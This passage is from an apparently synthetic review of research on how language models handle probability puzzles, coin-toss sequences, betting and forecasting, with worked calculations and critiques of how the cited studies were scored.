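where n is the number of births. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi used a version with about 100 births a month in one hospital and about 10 in the other. The standard deviation is 5 percentage points in the large hospital and about 16 in the small one. A month with more than 60% boys is therefore unusual in the large hospital, with a probability of about 1.8%, but fairly common in the small one, at about 17%.

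GPT-4 always solved Bini and colleagues' hospital question and always failed their bead question, choosing 9 draws from an urn of 10 beads over 15 draws from an urn of 100. If 60% of the beads in each urn are red, most of the beads drawn will be red 73% of the time with 9 draws and 79% of the time with 15. The question states the size of each urn, but the sizes are irrelevant because each bead is put back before the next draw. GPT-4 may have been misled because 9 out of 10 looks like a much more thorough sample than 15 out of 100.

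GPT-4 did much worse on a set of 205 multiple-choice questions in *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The set covers eight biases, with 40 questions on base rates and 30 on sample size. When GPT-4 had to choose an option, it got 68 questions (33.2%) right. It must therefore have got at least two of the 70 questions on base rates and sample size wrong, and probably many more, unless it got every other question wrong.

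GPT-4's score rose to 79.0% with a prompt to define the relevant bias and look for it. The size of the improvement suggests that GPT-4 could often apply the principle but did not do so unprompted, although naming the bias may simply have steered it away from the tempting option. The technical vocabulary in the disease problem already acts as a similar prompt.

### The Cognitive Reflection Test

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, consists of three short sums, each with a tempting wrong answer:

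- A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars, b + (b + 1) = 1.10, so b is 5 cents.
- Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The tempting answer is 100 minutes. Each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so the answer is still five.
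- A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. When did it cover half the lake? The tempting answer is day 24, but it was day 47, one doubling earlier.

More than 3,000 people averaged 1.24 correct answers out of three. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.7 and GPT-4 got all three right every time. The earlier January 2023 version of ChatGPT always solved the bat-and-ball problem but solved the lily-pad problem in only two of ten conversations, where it most often gave the human-like wrong answer of 24 days.

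These famous questions were probably in the models' training data, so Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 150 new ones, 50 of each type, for *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*. The correct answer to one is 59 days, but it is tempting to halve 60 and say 30. The researchers gave the questions to people and to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. The table shows the results for people and the three most capable models, as percentages of answers.

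| | Correct | Human-like error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that made no sense, such as "a lot". Larger models understood the questions better and began to make the same mistake as people, and the largest GPT-3 models made it more often than people did. These errors largely disappeared with ChatGPT. A researcher who had tested only GPT-3 could reasonably have concluded that larger models were becoming more like people.

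Weak arithmetic does not explain GPT-3's errors, because halving 60 also takes arithmetic. Hagendorff and colleagues also wrote 50 questions that needed no arithmetic but contained a false assumption, such as placing Barcelona's Sagrada Família church in another city. GPT-3-davinci-003 missed the false assumption 72% of the time, even though the researchers had checked that it could state the relevant fact. ChatGPT-3.5 identified the false assumption in 74% of the questions and ChatGPT-4 in 88%.

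Written reasoning is part of the explanation. GPT-3-davinci-003 usually replied with a short phrase, whereas 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers and 85% of ChatGPT-4's included some working. When the researchers told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, its human-like errors fell from 80% to 29%, but other errors rose from 15% to 43% and only 28% of its answers were correct. The model had usually replaced the human-like error with a badly planned or executed calculation.

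ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when the researchers told it to give the shortest possible answer without explanation. They suggest that it had developed good intuitions from seeing similar problems. To support this, they put solved examples before each question they gave GPT-3-davinci-003. Two examples raised its accuracy on the machine questions from 2% to 92%, and seven raised its accuracy on the doubling questions from 12% to 92%.

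In that experiment, the model may have needed to learn only two shortcuts, because repeating the time in the question solves every machine question and subtracting one from the total solves every doubling question. A model that had learned only to subtract one would fail one of Chen and colleagues' business versions of the doubling question, which asks when a warehouse that fills up in 48 weeks was a quarter full. The answer is 46 weeks, not 47. GPT-4 was usually right on this version, so it cannot have been relying on that shortcut alone. GPT-3.5 was not reliably right, but it also struggled with a factory version that kept the original "half".

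### Errors that are not human

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi got less favourable results in August and September 2023, when they gave seven models twelve tasks, ten times each. Every model did worse on the tasks that involved calculation than on the others. This seems to contradict the idea that stated numbers make a question easy for a model, but they scored this comparison more strictly, counting an answer as correct only if both the result and the reasoning were right.

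Scores fall considerably when a correct answer must also have sound reasoning. On the calculation tasks, Google's Bard answered correctly with sound reasoning in 20% of its attempts and with faulty reasoning in another 39%. The two smaller Llama 2 models never solved a calculation task with sound reasoning. Across all twelve tasks, GPT-4 answered correctly 81% of the time, but its reasoning was wrong in about one in seven of those cases. Only 4% of its answers were human-like errors, and 15% were wrong in some other way.

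Some of these errors would be strange in a person. In a task about checking the postage on letters, Bard correctly worked out that two letters needed turning over, then gave only one as its answer. Models also gave right and wrong answers to the same question in different runs. The models in Bini and colleagues' experiment were more consistent, perhaps because it used a fairly low temperature and a rigid answer format, whereas Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi left the models on their default settings and let them write freely.

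One of the twelve tasks is a version of the disease problem. One person in 10,000 has HIV, and a test detects every case but gives a false positive for 0.01% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people you would expect one true positive and one false positive, so someone who tests positive has a 50% chance of having HIV. When the researchers restated the problem in counts, every model except the Llama 2 versions did better, as people do. Easier versions of two other puzzles did not help the models in the same way.

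All seven models are now obsolete, and arithmetic errors are among the easier faults to fix because a model can use a calculator.

### When the model has to count

A question can contain all the information needed to calculate the odds without giving them as a number. In *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, Zaroukian tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on such questions in November 2024. Each prompt described 100 coin flips, or 100 draws from a bag of black and white balls, with one result coming up 70 times and the other 30. Half of the prompts gave these totals, and the other half listed all 100 results one by one.

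When given the list, GPT-4o mini usually began by summarising it, and the summary was wrong. In one case it counted 62 black balls and 48 white ones, a total of 110, although there were only 100 draws. In others it described the two colours as "roughly equal". Zaroukian attributes this to language models relying on statistical associations between words instead of following a counting rule. The disease problem would become much harder for such a model if it got a list of 1,000 patients instead of the prevalence.

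When asked for only the next result, GPT-4o mini still nearly always chose the more common one, which is the rational answer, despite miscounting. The right choice depends only on which result has occurred more often, so it can be made with a poor count.

When asked for the next ten results, the model chose the more common one 81% of the time for coins and 84% for balls. The best strategy is to choose the more common result every time, which would be right 70% of the time on average if the 70:30 split continued. The model's mixture would be right about 62% of the time for coins and 64% for balls. The model did not do reliably better when the prompt gave the totals, so counting was not the only problem. It may also have taken the request as one for a realistic-looking sequence, in which case the mixture would not be a mistake.

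### A reworded question with a different answer

Testers often change the story around a famous problem to see whether a model can still solve it. This works only if the new version has the same answer. In Chen and colleagues' study, the third version of the disease problem, about a shop selling smartphones, appears not to have the same answer as the original.

In one prompt used by Chen and colleagues, one phone in 1,000 is defective, and when customers return the phone, "5% of the time, the phone is not actually damaged". The question is how likely a returned phone is to be defective. Taken literally, the wording implies 95%, but they scored 1.96% as correct, as in the original problem. GPT-4 answered 1.96% all 30 times.

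On a plain reading, though, the prompt has already given the answer. If 5% of returned phones are fine, the other 95% are not. The 5% in the disease problem is a share of healthy people, but here it is a share of returns, so the two figures play different roles:

- Disease problem: P(positive | healthy) = 5%
- Smartphone problem: P(not damaged | returned) = 5%

To get 1.96%, you have to assume that customers return 5% of working phones. Out of 1,000 phones, they would then return about 50 working ones and one defective one. About 98% of returned phones would work, which contradicts the 5% in the prompt.

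"Damaged" and "defective" might instead mean different things, in which case the prompt doesn't contain enough information for an answer. The final question is also muddled. It asks about "a customer returning a defective Smartphone X", and taken literally, the chance that this customer's phone is defective is 100%. Neither reading gives 1.96%.

GPT-4's perfect score on this version is therefore difficult to interpret. The model may have recognised a badly worded copy of the disease problem and answered the question the researchers meant to ask. Or it may have applied the usual formula to "1 in 1,000" and "5%" without checking what the 5% referred to. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by giving the model a clearly worded version in which the answer is 95%. Leaving out the smartphone question does not change the main result, because GPT-4 solved the disease and widget versions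 in all 60 attempts.

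## Coin tosses, streaks and forecasts from past values

Research on how language models handle coin tosses seems to contradict itself. Models give the right probability for the next toss of a fair coin, yet when they make up a series of tosses, they switch between heads and tails too often. Researchers report both results under the name "gambler's fallacy", along with experiments in which models play slot machines. It helps to separate three tasks: stating the probability after a streak, producing a random sequence, and betting or forecasting over many rounds.

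### What a streak should change

Two events are independent if the outcome of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Tosses of a fair coin are independent, so

P(tails | four heads in a row) = P(tails) = 0.5

People misjudge streaks in two opposite ways. After a run of heads, someone who commits the gambler's fallacy thinks tails has become more likely, while someone with a hot-hand belief expects the run to continue. The term "hot hand" comes from basketball, where fans think a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again.

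Both beliefs are wrong about a fair coin, but expecting a streak to continue can be sensible elsewhere. A basketball player may be having a good day, and a stranger's coin that lands heads twenty times in a row is probably not fair. A test of either fallacy must therefore make clear that the odds are fixed.

Bini and colleagues' coin question does this by calling the coin "unbiased". GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B all gave the rational answer of 0.5 in every one of their 100 calls. The test is easy, though, because the prompt gives only the result of the last toss, so a model that passes could still go wrong after a streak such as six heads in a row.

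### Producing a random sequence

To test whether a made-up sequence looks random, count how often it switches from heads to tails or back. Fifty tosses contain 49 neighbouring pairs, and a fair coin switches in half of them on average:

49 × 0.5 = 24.5 switches

People who try to imitate a coin switch about 60% of the time, which gives

49 × 0.6 = 29.4 switches

A single sequence is weak evidence, because a fair coin produces 30 or more switches in about 8% of 50-toss sequences. But the average over 30 sequences has a standard error of only about 0.64 switches, so an excess of 4.9 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

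Frequent switching also makes long streaks less common. A fair coin gives at least one run of five or more identical results in 82% of 50-toss sequences, compared with 54% when the switching rate is 60%.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, ran this kind of test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. The main prompt was "Flip 20 fair coins." They cut the answers into overlapping stretches of eight tosses and compared them with a true coin and with published data on people. A stretch of eight has seven neighbouring pairs, so a fair coin averages 3.5 switches between heads and tails. People average about 4.2. Most models averaged around 5, or 71% of pairs, even at high temperatures. At temperature 0, GPT-4 often alternated perfectly.

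The models exaggerated other human habits too. About 80% of people start a sequence with heads, but over 94% of the models' sequences started that way. The models almost never produced three heads in a row. When prompted for a single toss, Llama 3 returned heads all 660 times at temperatures up to 1.

The models' sequences were also easier to predict than people's. Van Koevering and Kleinberg fitted a statistical model that predicted each eighth toss from the previous seven, and measured its average squared error. With a fair coin, the best strategy is always to predict 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25. The best predictions of human sequences reduce the error to just over 0.24. For most language models the error was lower than that, and at low temperatures it was far below 0.25. The exception was GPT-3.5, which produced some long runs and whose tosses at high temperatures were about as hard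 to predict as a person's.

Unlike a person, a language model draws each token at random from its own probabilities, so it could produce a perfectly random sequence by giving heads and tails 50% each at every step. Instead, it gives too much probability to the side that didn't come up last. Raising the temperature only partly corrects this. A 70% chance of switching at temperature 1 is still 64% at 1.5, and above 1.5 the models' answers began to turn into nonsense.

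### Do the models think tails is due?

The gambler's fallacy would produce over-alternation, but so can other causes. Llama 3 began 97% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads, an opening that a fair coin produces 6% of the time. It seems more likely that the model was repeating a stock sequence than that it was acting on a belief about chance.

Switching rates also depend on the output format. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked for letters separated by spaces, the small version of Llama 3 switched 65% of the time. Without spaces, it switched only 38% of the time, so its streaks were too long. GPT-4's rate fell from 68% to 60%. Removing the spaces reversed Llama 3's apparent bias from the gambler's fallacy to the hot-hand fallacy, which suggests that switching rates don't measure a belief about chance.

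A more direct check is to show a model some past results and read off the probability it gives to heads as the next token:

| Model | Chance of heads after four heads | Chance of heads after four tails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 74% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 74% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 | 27% | 21% |

Only GPT-4 clearly favoured the opposite side after both streaks, and it did so much more strongly than human gamblers do. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 favoured another head after four heads, while Gemma 2 favoured tails after either streak. These probabilities come from a different prompt from the 20-toss sequences, so they can't be converted directly into switching rates.

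The coin item in the study of 18 biases has the same limitation. Chen and colleagues list it under "The Hot-Hand and Gambler's Fallacies", but the prompt asks the model to generate 50 fair coin tosses, writing heads as 1 and tails as 0, and never asks how likely any outcome is. GPT-4 alternated too often, and more than GPT-3.5. This shows that it imitated a coin poorly, but it might still give the correct probability every time if asked.

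Their two business versions have the model decide at random, for each of 50 days, whether to hold extra stock or put a product on sale. Spreading the extra-stock or sale days evenly may be good management, but the prompt specifies random choices.

Over-alternation matters in practice whatever its cause. In one of Van Koevering and Kleinberg's prompts, the model has to assign 20 patients at random to a treatment or a control group. The small version of Llama 3.1 switched groups 80% of the time. A doctor who noticed the pattern could often guess the next patient's group and use that guess to decide whom to enrol, which randomisation is meant to prevent. Van Koevering and Kleinberg recommend using an ordinary random number generator instead, and a model that can run code can call one.

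### Betting on a losing machine

Betting adds a decision to the judgement about chance. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. The machine pays three times the stake with a probability of 30%, so for each dollar staked a player can expect to make

0.3 × 3 − 1 = −$0.10

The model could stop at any time, and stopping immediately gives the highest average result. Every bet was $10 in one version, while in the other the model chose a stake from $5 to $100. The researchers, most of them at South Korea's Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology, tested all 32 combinations of five optional additions to the prompt. Three were instructions to set its own target, maximise its reward or look for hidden patterns, and the other two gave the payout and the win rate. Each model played 1,600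 games in each version.

| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, own stakes | Average loss, $10 bets | Average loss, own stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21% | $2 | $11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6% | $2 | $7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 48% | $5 | $27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 21% | $5 | $52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72% | $10 | $60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5% | $4 | $17 |

All six are small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, so the rates say little about the strongest models of late 2026.

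Bet size alone explains some of the difference between the two versions, because going bankrupt takes at least ten losses with $10 bets but can take only one with a $100 bet. Of the 769 games in which Gemini 2.5 Flash chose its stakes and went bankrupt, 320 ended on a single large first bet. The bankruptcy rate also doesn't measure how long a model plays or how much it loses. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt about equally often, but Claude played five times as many rounds and lost almost five times as much.

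Lee and colleagues dealt with the arithmetic by giving both versions the same maximum bet. The model had to bet exactly that amount each round in one version and could bet any amount up to it in the other. With a maximum of $70 and all five additions in the prompt, bankruptcy was still much more common when the model chose its bet: 40% against 0% for GPT-4o-mini, 56% against 2% for GPT-4.1-mini and 62% against 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two GPT models often refused to play when the bet was fixed at $70, which accounts for part of their gap, but Gemini played every game in both versions.

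A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B added one freedom at a time:

| What the model could choose, besides stopping | Bankrupt | Bet again after a first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the stake was $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 |
| One stake for the whole game, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | 1.9 |
| A new stake every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 |
| A new stake every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 |

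The model went bankrupt much more often when it could change its stake after a loss. Lee and colleagues conclude that this is where loss chasing (trying to win back lost money) happens. But the average stake was lowest, at about $31, in the two conditions with the most bankruptcies. The risk for this model came from continuing to play, because the machine takes 10% of everything staked. Having to name an amount every round may itself encourage another bet.

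There is also some evidence that models raise their stakes after a loss, but it is hard to interpret. After one loss, the share of the balance that models bet rose by an average of 58% when they chose their stakes and 10% when the bet was fixed. The 10% rise is automatic, because $10 is a larger share of $90 than of $100. The 58% figure is inflated because Lee and colleagues count every fall as zero. By that method, a model that picked $10 or $20 at random each round would show an average rise of 25% on an unchanged balance, even though it was not chasing losses.

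In a second game, prompts telling the model to set its own goal raised the bankruptcy rate across the six models from about 19% to 36%. The four commercial models accounted for nearly all of the increase. Each round, the model could leave or choose among three gambles, which paid 1.8 times the stake with a 50% chance, 3.6 times with 25% or 9 times with 10%. All three lose 10% of the stake on average, so choosing the 10% gamble only adds risk. Models also raised their goals during play in 25–37% of games with a goal prompt and in almost none without, counting only goals they stated outright.

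According to Ynetnews' *Top AI models show signs of real gambling addiction*, the models in the slot-machine study displayed the gambler's fallacy. The paper by Lee and colleagues gives little support for this. A higher stake after a loss could reflect a belief that a win is due, but it could equally reflect an attempt to recover losses or reach a target. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that four losses in a row suggested "a potential cold streak", it was predicting more losses, which is the opposite error. One of the word lists used to search the models' explanations classes both "due" and "cold streak" as gambler's fallacy, so its counts cannot separate the two errors. Phrases about winning back losses showed the most consistent pattern, becoming more common in five of the six models when they chose their stakes.

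In the current version of their paper, Lee and colleagues measured the average difference in internal activity between rounds with bold and cautious bets in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Adding this difference to a model's activity raised its stakes. They say explicitly that they have not traced a circuit, although Ynetnews reports that they found circuits for risk and caution. The term "addiction" here refers to the models' betting pattern and does not imply a craving.

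### Forecasting from past values

In a coin toss or a slot machine the past is irrelevant, but in many series it carries some information. A common model of such a series is the autoregressive process

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + noise

where xₜ is the value at time t, μ is a constant and ρ (rho) is the persistence, or how much of one value carries over to the next. If ρ is 0, each value is independent of the last, as with coin tosses. If ρ is 1, every shock is permanent.

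Suppose μ is 0, ρ is 0.4 and the latest value is 50. The best forecast for the next value is 0.4 × 50 = 20. The influence of the latest value shrinks at every step, so the best forecast five steps ahead is 0.4⁵ × 50, or about 0.5.

A forecast shows how much persistence the forecaster assumes. Someone who predicts that 35 will follow a value of 50 is forecasting as if ρ were 35 ÷ 50 = 0.7, the "perceived ρ". A forecaster whose perceived ρ is above the true ρ is over-extrapolating, or expecting too much of the recent past to continue. Researchers estimate perceived ρ from many forecasts, as the slope of the line relating forecasts to current values.

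Afrouzi and colleagues found in 2023 that people over-extrapolate, most of all when the true ρ is low. Bini and colleagues repeated the experiment with the six of their models that could read charts. They set μ to 0 and the standard deviation of the noise to 20, and simulated 100 series for each of six values of ρ from 0 to 1. Each model saw a chart of the first 40 values and forecast the next two. It then saw one more value and forecast again, for five rounds in all, with its earlier forecasts still in the conversation.

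In one-step-ahead forecasts, the perceived ρ of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro was close to the true value. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Bini and colleagues class as smaller models, over-extrapolated as people do, with the largest errors at low values of ρ.

The three larger models lost their advantage when forecasting five steps ahead, where they over-extrapolated too, again most strongly when ρ was low. People's forecasts also get worse at longer horizons. A five-step forecast requires multiplying by ρ four more times than a one-step forecast, and a forecaster who skips some of those multiplications will look too confident in the current trend.

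The measure exaggerates these long-range errors, however. To get the perceived ρ from a forecast five steps ahead, you take the fifth root. In the example above, suppose a model predicts 4 instead of 0.5. That is a small error when random shocks have a standard deviation of 20, but the perceived ρ is

(4 ÷ 50)^(1/5) ≈ 0.60

rather than 0.4. If the true ρ were 0, predicting 1 instead of 0 would give a perceived ρ of 0.46. So the wide gaps at low values of ρ need not mean that the forecasts were badly wrong. The same caution applies to the human results, and the one-step results are free of the problem.

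In the first experiment, the prompt described the series only as a "stable random process". Another version gave the equation, stated that ρ was between 0 and 1 and explained that the shocks were independent. The extra description worsened the one-step forecasts of the three larger models, pushing their perceived ρ above the true value, whereas Afrouzi and colleagues had found that it made no difference to people. Bini and colleagues suggest information overload. Another possibility is that the description leads the model to expect persistence, because it specifies a process in which the past carries over without saying how much, and textbook examples usually have a fairly high ρ.

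Over-extrapolation is the opposite of over-alternation, so no single mistaken belief about streaks could explain both. If heads counts as 1 and tails as −1, a sequence that switches 60% of the time has a ρ of 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, while a fair coin has a ρ of 0. People put too little persistence into a sequence when they imitate a coin, and see too much when they read a chart. GPT-4 resembles people on both tasks, at least when it forecasts five steps ahead.

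### Stating a rule and acting on it

When asked for the chance of tails, GPT-4 can output the text "0.5" with near certainty, because introductions to probability routinely state that each toss is independent. To produce a random sequence, it has to assign a probability of 0.5 to each of the tokens for heads and tails at every toss, with its own earlier tosses in context. Answering "0.5" does not cause the model to assign those probabilities.

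The same split appears in rock-paper-scissors, where the safest strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. Van Koevering and Kleinberg cite two studies from 2025 in which models stated this strategy correctly but did not follow it.

The slot-machine game has more steps between the rule and the action. The model needs the odds, and then has to work out that the bet loses money, conclude that it should stop, and stop. Lee and colleagues supplied some of these steps in the prompt. Giving both the payout and the win rate had a small effect. Prompts that included both had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower than other prompts with the same number of additions.

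Telling the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once gives the best expected result had a much larger effect. In a separate set of games with a maximum stake of $70, this reduced bankruptcy among models choosing their own stakes from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15% to 0% for Gemma 2 9B. These two models could evidently act on the conclusion but often did not reach it from the numbers. Llama 3.1 8B still went bankrupt in 47% of games, down from 82%, so it often failed to act on the conclusion even when given it.

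A model may keep playing because it is acting the part of a gambler rather than because it misjudges the odds. The basic prompt includes the line "You are playing a slot machine game at a casino", and the money is imaginary. Telling a model that stopping is best is also close to telling it to stop, so the improvement may come as much from following instructions as from better reasoning.

None of these experiments gave the same model all the tasks with the same streak. A tester could show a model six heads in a row and, in separate calls, ask for the probability of tails, offer a choice between equal bets on heads and tails, and ask it to continue the sequence. A model that answers 0.5 but consistently bets on tails would be failing to apply a rule it can state. If it answered 0.5 and bet on each side equally often, but nearly always continued the sequence with tails, its only fault would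 be imitating a coin badly.

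## Familiar puzzles and disguised versions of them

Textbooks often explain the answer to the Linda problem, so a language model that answers it correctly may have worked the answer out or may be repeating it from its training text. Testing the model on an altered version of the question can sometimes show which.

A tester can keep the structure of the problem and change the story. A model that only remembers the original should then do worse, while one that works the problem out should do about as well as before. The tester can also keep the story and change the structure so that the famous answer becomes wrong. This is a sharper test, because a model that relies on recall should make the specific mistake of giving the famous answer.

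Recall and reasoning overlap. A student who recognises a disguised problem and applies the method learned in class is reasoning in the ordinary sense. The concern is that a model may have learned the answer without the method.

### Token bias

*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tests models by changing words that don't affect a problem's logic. A model has token bias if these changes shift its answers in a predictable direction. For example, GPT-4 and Claude models solved a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest of 25 horses more often than they solved versions with other animals and numbers.

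The test compares matched pairs of questions. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model solves only the original, and c the number in which it solves only the altered version. If the change makes no difference, b and c should be about equal, and

z = (c − b) ÷ √(b + c)

should rarely fall outside the range from −2 to 2. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues put a solved example before each of 500 conjunction problems. The example was either the Linda problem or a similar one about a man called Bob. GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 problems only with Linda and 13 only with Bob, so z is −8.7. GPT-4o showed no such effect (14 against 18) unless the prompt also told it to think step by step (64 against 22).

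Jiang and colleagues attribute the effect to the name "Linda", but their Bob example also has a different biography and lists the two options in the opposite order. Bob's job also suits him, whereas bank telling doesn't suit Linda. Any of these differences could have made the example less helpful.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that knowing the Linda problem doesn't protect a model from the conjunction fallacy. They wrote 400 new problems in which the longer option adds a detail that fits the description. For example, Kai is a community leader who cares about his cultural heritage. Is he more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker who takes part in cultural preservation groups? They then replaced the fitting detail with an irrelevant one, such as learning the ukulele. GPT-4 Turbo solved 357 of the 400 problems only when the detail was irrelevant,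 so it got at least 89% of the original versions wrong. GPT-4 mostly answered the Linda problem correctly when Bini and colleagues asked it. With three solved examples in the prompt, the number of problems GPT-4 Turbo solved only with the irrelevant detail fell from 357 to 38, so it could apply the rule once it had seen what kind of problem this was.

### Twenty counterintuitive problems

The fullest recent study, *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), tested models from eight companies on 50 standard exercises from a university textbook and 20 problems that tempt people into a wrong answer. The models included ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4, and each ran with and without written-out reasoning. Each of the 16 resulting configurations answered every problem four times at temperature 1.

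Average accuracy was 0.96 on the textbook exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems. Nine of the 16 configurations scored above 0.99 on the exercises, but the best score on the counterintuitive problems was ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking's 0.84.

Avena, Bet and Busoni's *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026) gives the 20 problems with solutions. In one, a table holds 10,000 coins, of which 9,999 are fair and one always lands heads. The host picks nine at random and tosses each ten times, and all 90 tosses come up heads. It is tempting to conclude that the biased coin must be among the nine. But there is only one biased coin, so at least eight fair coins must have landed heads ten times in a row whatever the explanation. The only question is whether the ninth did too, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The odds that the biased coin is among the nine are therefore

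(9 ÷ 9,991) × 1,024 ≈ 0.92

This is a probability of about 48%.

Several of the others are famous puzzles in disguise:

| Familiar puzzle | Disguised version | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linda the bank teller | Alice has four dogs, all well behaved so far. Is one of them, Hercules, more likely to be bad, or bad but well groomed? | Bad |
| A passenger takes a random seat on a full plane, and anyone whose seat is taken picks another at random. Does the last passenger get the right seat? | An untrained dog enters a random kennel, followed by 46 trained dogs | Probability 1/2 |
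| A fairly reliable witness names the colour of a taxi | A blindfolded man who is right 85% of the time says that an apple is green, when 10% of the apples are | Probability 17/44, or 39% |

Avena and colleagues found that the models solved nearly all the classic puzzles, except Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group can reverse when the groups are combined. Their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on disguised versions of the puzzles. The configurations without written-out reasoning did worst.

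### The golden sheep

One of the 20 problems keeps the story of the famous Monty Hall problem but reverses the answer. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. You choose a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers to let you switch to the remaining one. You should switch. Your first door had a 1/3 chance of hiding the car, and the host can always reveal a goat, so the other door now has a 2/3 chance.

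In the altered version, the animals are sheep, and one of them belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to get it back. You want this "golden sheep" instead of the car. You can recognise it but the host can't, so when both of the remaining doors hide sheep, the host opens one at random. You choose a door, and the host opens another to reveal the ordinary sheep. Should you switch?

Imagine 300 games in which each prize is behind your first door 100 times:

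| Behind your first door | Games | Games in which the host reveals the ordinary sheep | Behind the other closed door in those games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 100 | 100 | Car |
| Ordinary sheep | 100 | 0 | – |
| Car | 100 | 50 | Golden sheep |

If your door hides the golden sheep, the host has to open the door with the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep only half the time. The ordinary sheep therefore appears in 150 games, and in 100 of them the golden sheep is behind your door. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

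P(golden sheep behind your door | ordinary sheep revealed) = (1/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

You should keep your first door. Several models said to switch, although Avena and colleagues don't say how many.

As in the original game, the other door hides the car with a probability of 2/3. A model that has learned this result only needs to account for the fact that you no longer want the car. The models that answered "switch" seem to have repeated the original advice without adjusting it for the new goal.

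The models make this mistake because they have learned the correct answer to the classic game, so it isn't a human-like error either. In a 1995 experiment by Donald Granberg and Thad Brown, only 13% of participants switched doors in the classic game. Someone who sticks with the first door out of habit gets the golden-sheep version right by luck.

### How much the scores show

The drop from 0.96 to 0.59 may reflect more than bias, because the two sets of problems differ in more than their appeal to intuition. In one of the 20, Alice and Bob look under 100 cups in different orders, and the first to see two heads wins. Finding the ratio of their chances means adding up dozens of cases. A model could fail through poor calculation rather than by accepting the intuitive answer that the two are equally likely to win, and the accuracy scores don't distinguish between these errors.

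With only 20 problems, each is worth five percentage points, so a few doubtful answers in the key matter. Avena and colleagues accept two answers to one problem about a lying guard, but at least three others also depend on how you read them:

- A thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob "saw that one of the two plants was a petunia". The key gives the probability that both are petunias as 1/2, which is right if Bob glimpsed one particular plant. If Bob knows only that at least one is a petunia, the answer is exactly 1/3.
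- Carlo beats Anna in 70% of running races, 90% of swimming races and every cycling race. The key says that Anna could still have "a very high probability" of winning a race that combines all three. But Carlo loses the run 30% of the time and the swim 10%, so he must win all three stages at least 60% of the time. Anna's chance is therefore at most 40%, unless combining the stages changes the odds for each of them.
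- In a problem about two envelopes of money, the key's answer of 8.06 million assumes that the prizes are whole numbers of millions. If they can be any whole number of currency units, the answer is about 7.93 million.

A model that took the other reading in all three and solved everything else would score 0.85, almost the same as ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking's 0.84. That may be a coincidence, but it makes it hard to attribute the best model's lost points to a failure of reasoning. The triathlon also appears to be the disguised version of Simpson's paradox, so a doubtful answer probably contributes to the drop of more than 20%.

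Two other problems affect this comparison. Some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle through its disguise, which would make the drop too small. A disguised puzzle can also be harder than the original, which would make the drop too large. Avena and colleagues left the envelope problem out of the comparison for this reason.

A drop in accuracy after rewording does not prove that a model had memorised a particular puzzle, because models can do better with familiar wording even when there is no famous answer to remember. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) changed "front" and "behind" to "left" and "right" in problems about the order of objects. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, partly because it answered "yes" to 78% of the left-right questions when half of the correct answers were "no". But Qwen3.5-27B became more consistent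 after the same change. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced familiar names in documents with fictitious ones. All nine models then did worse on one type of reasoning question, but only three reliably did worse on another.

### The same riddles given to people

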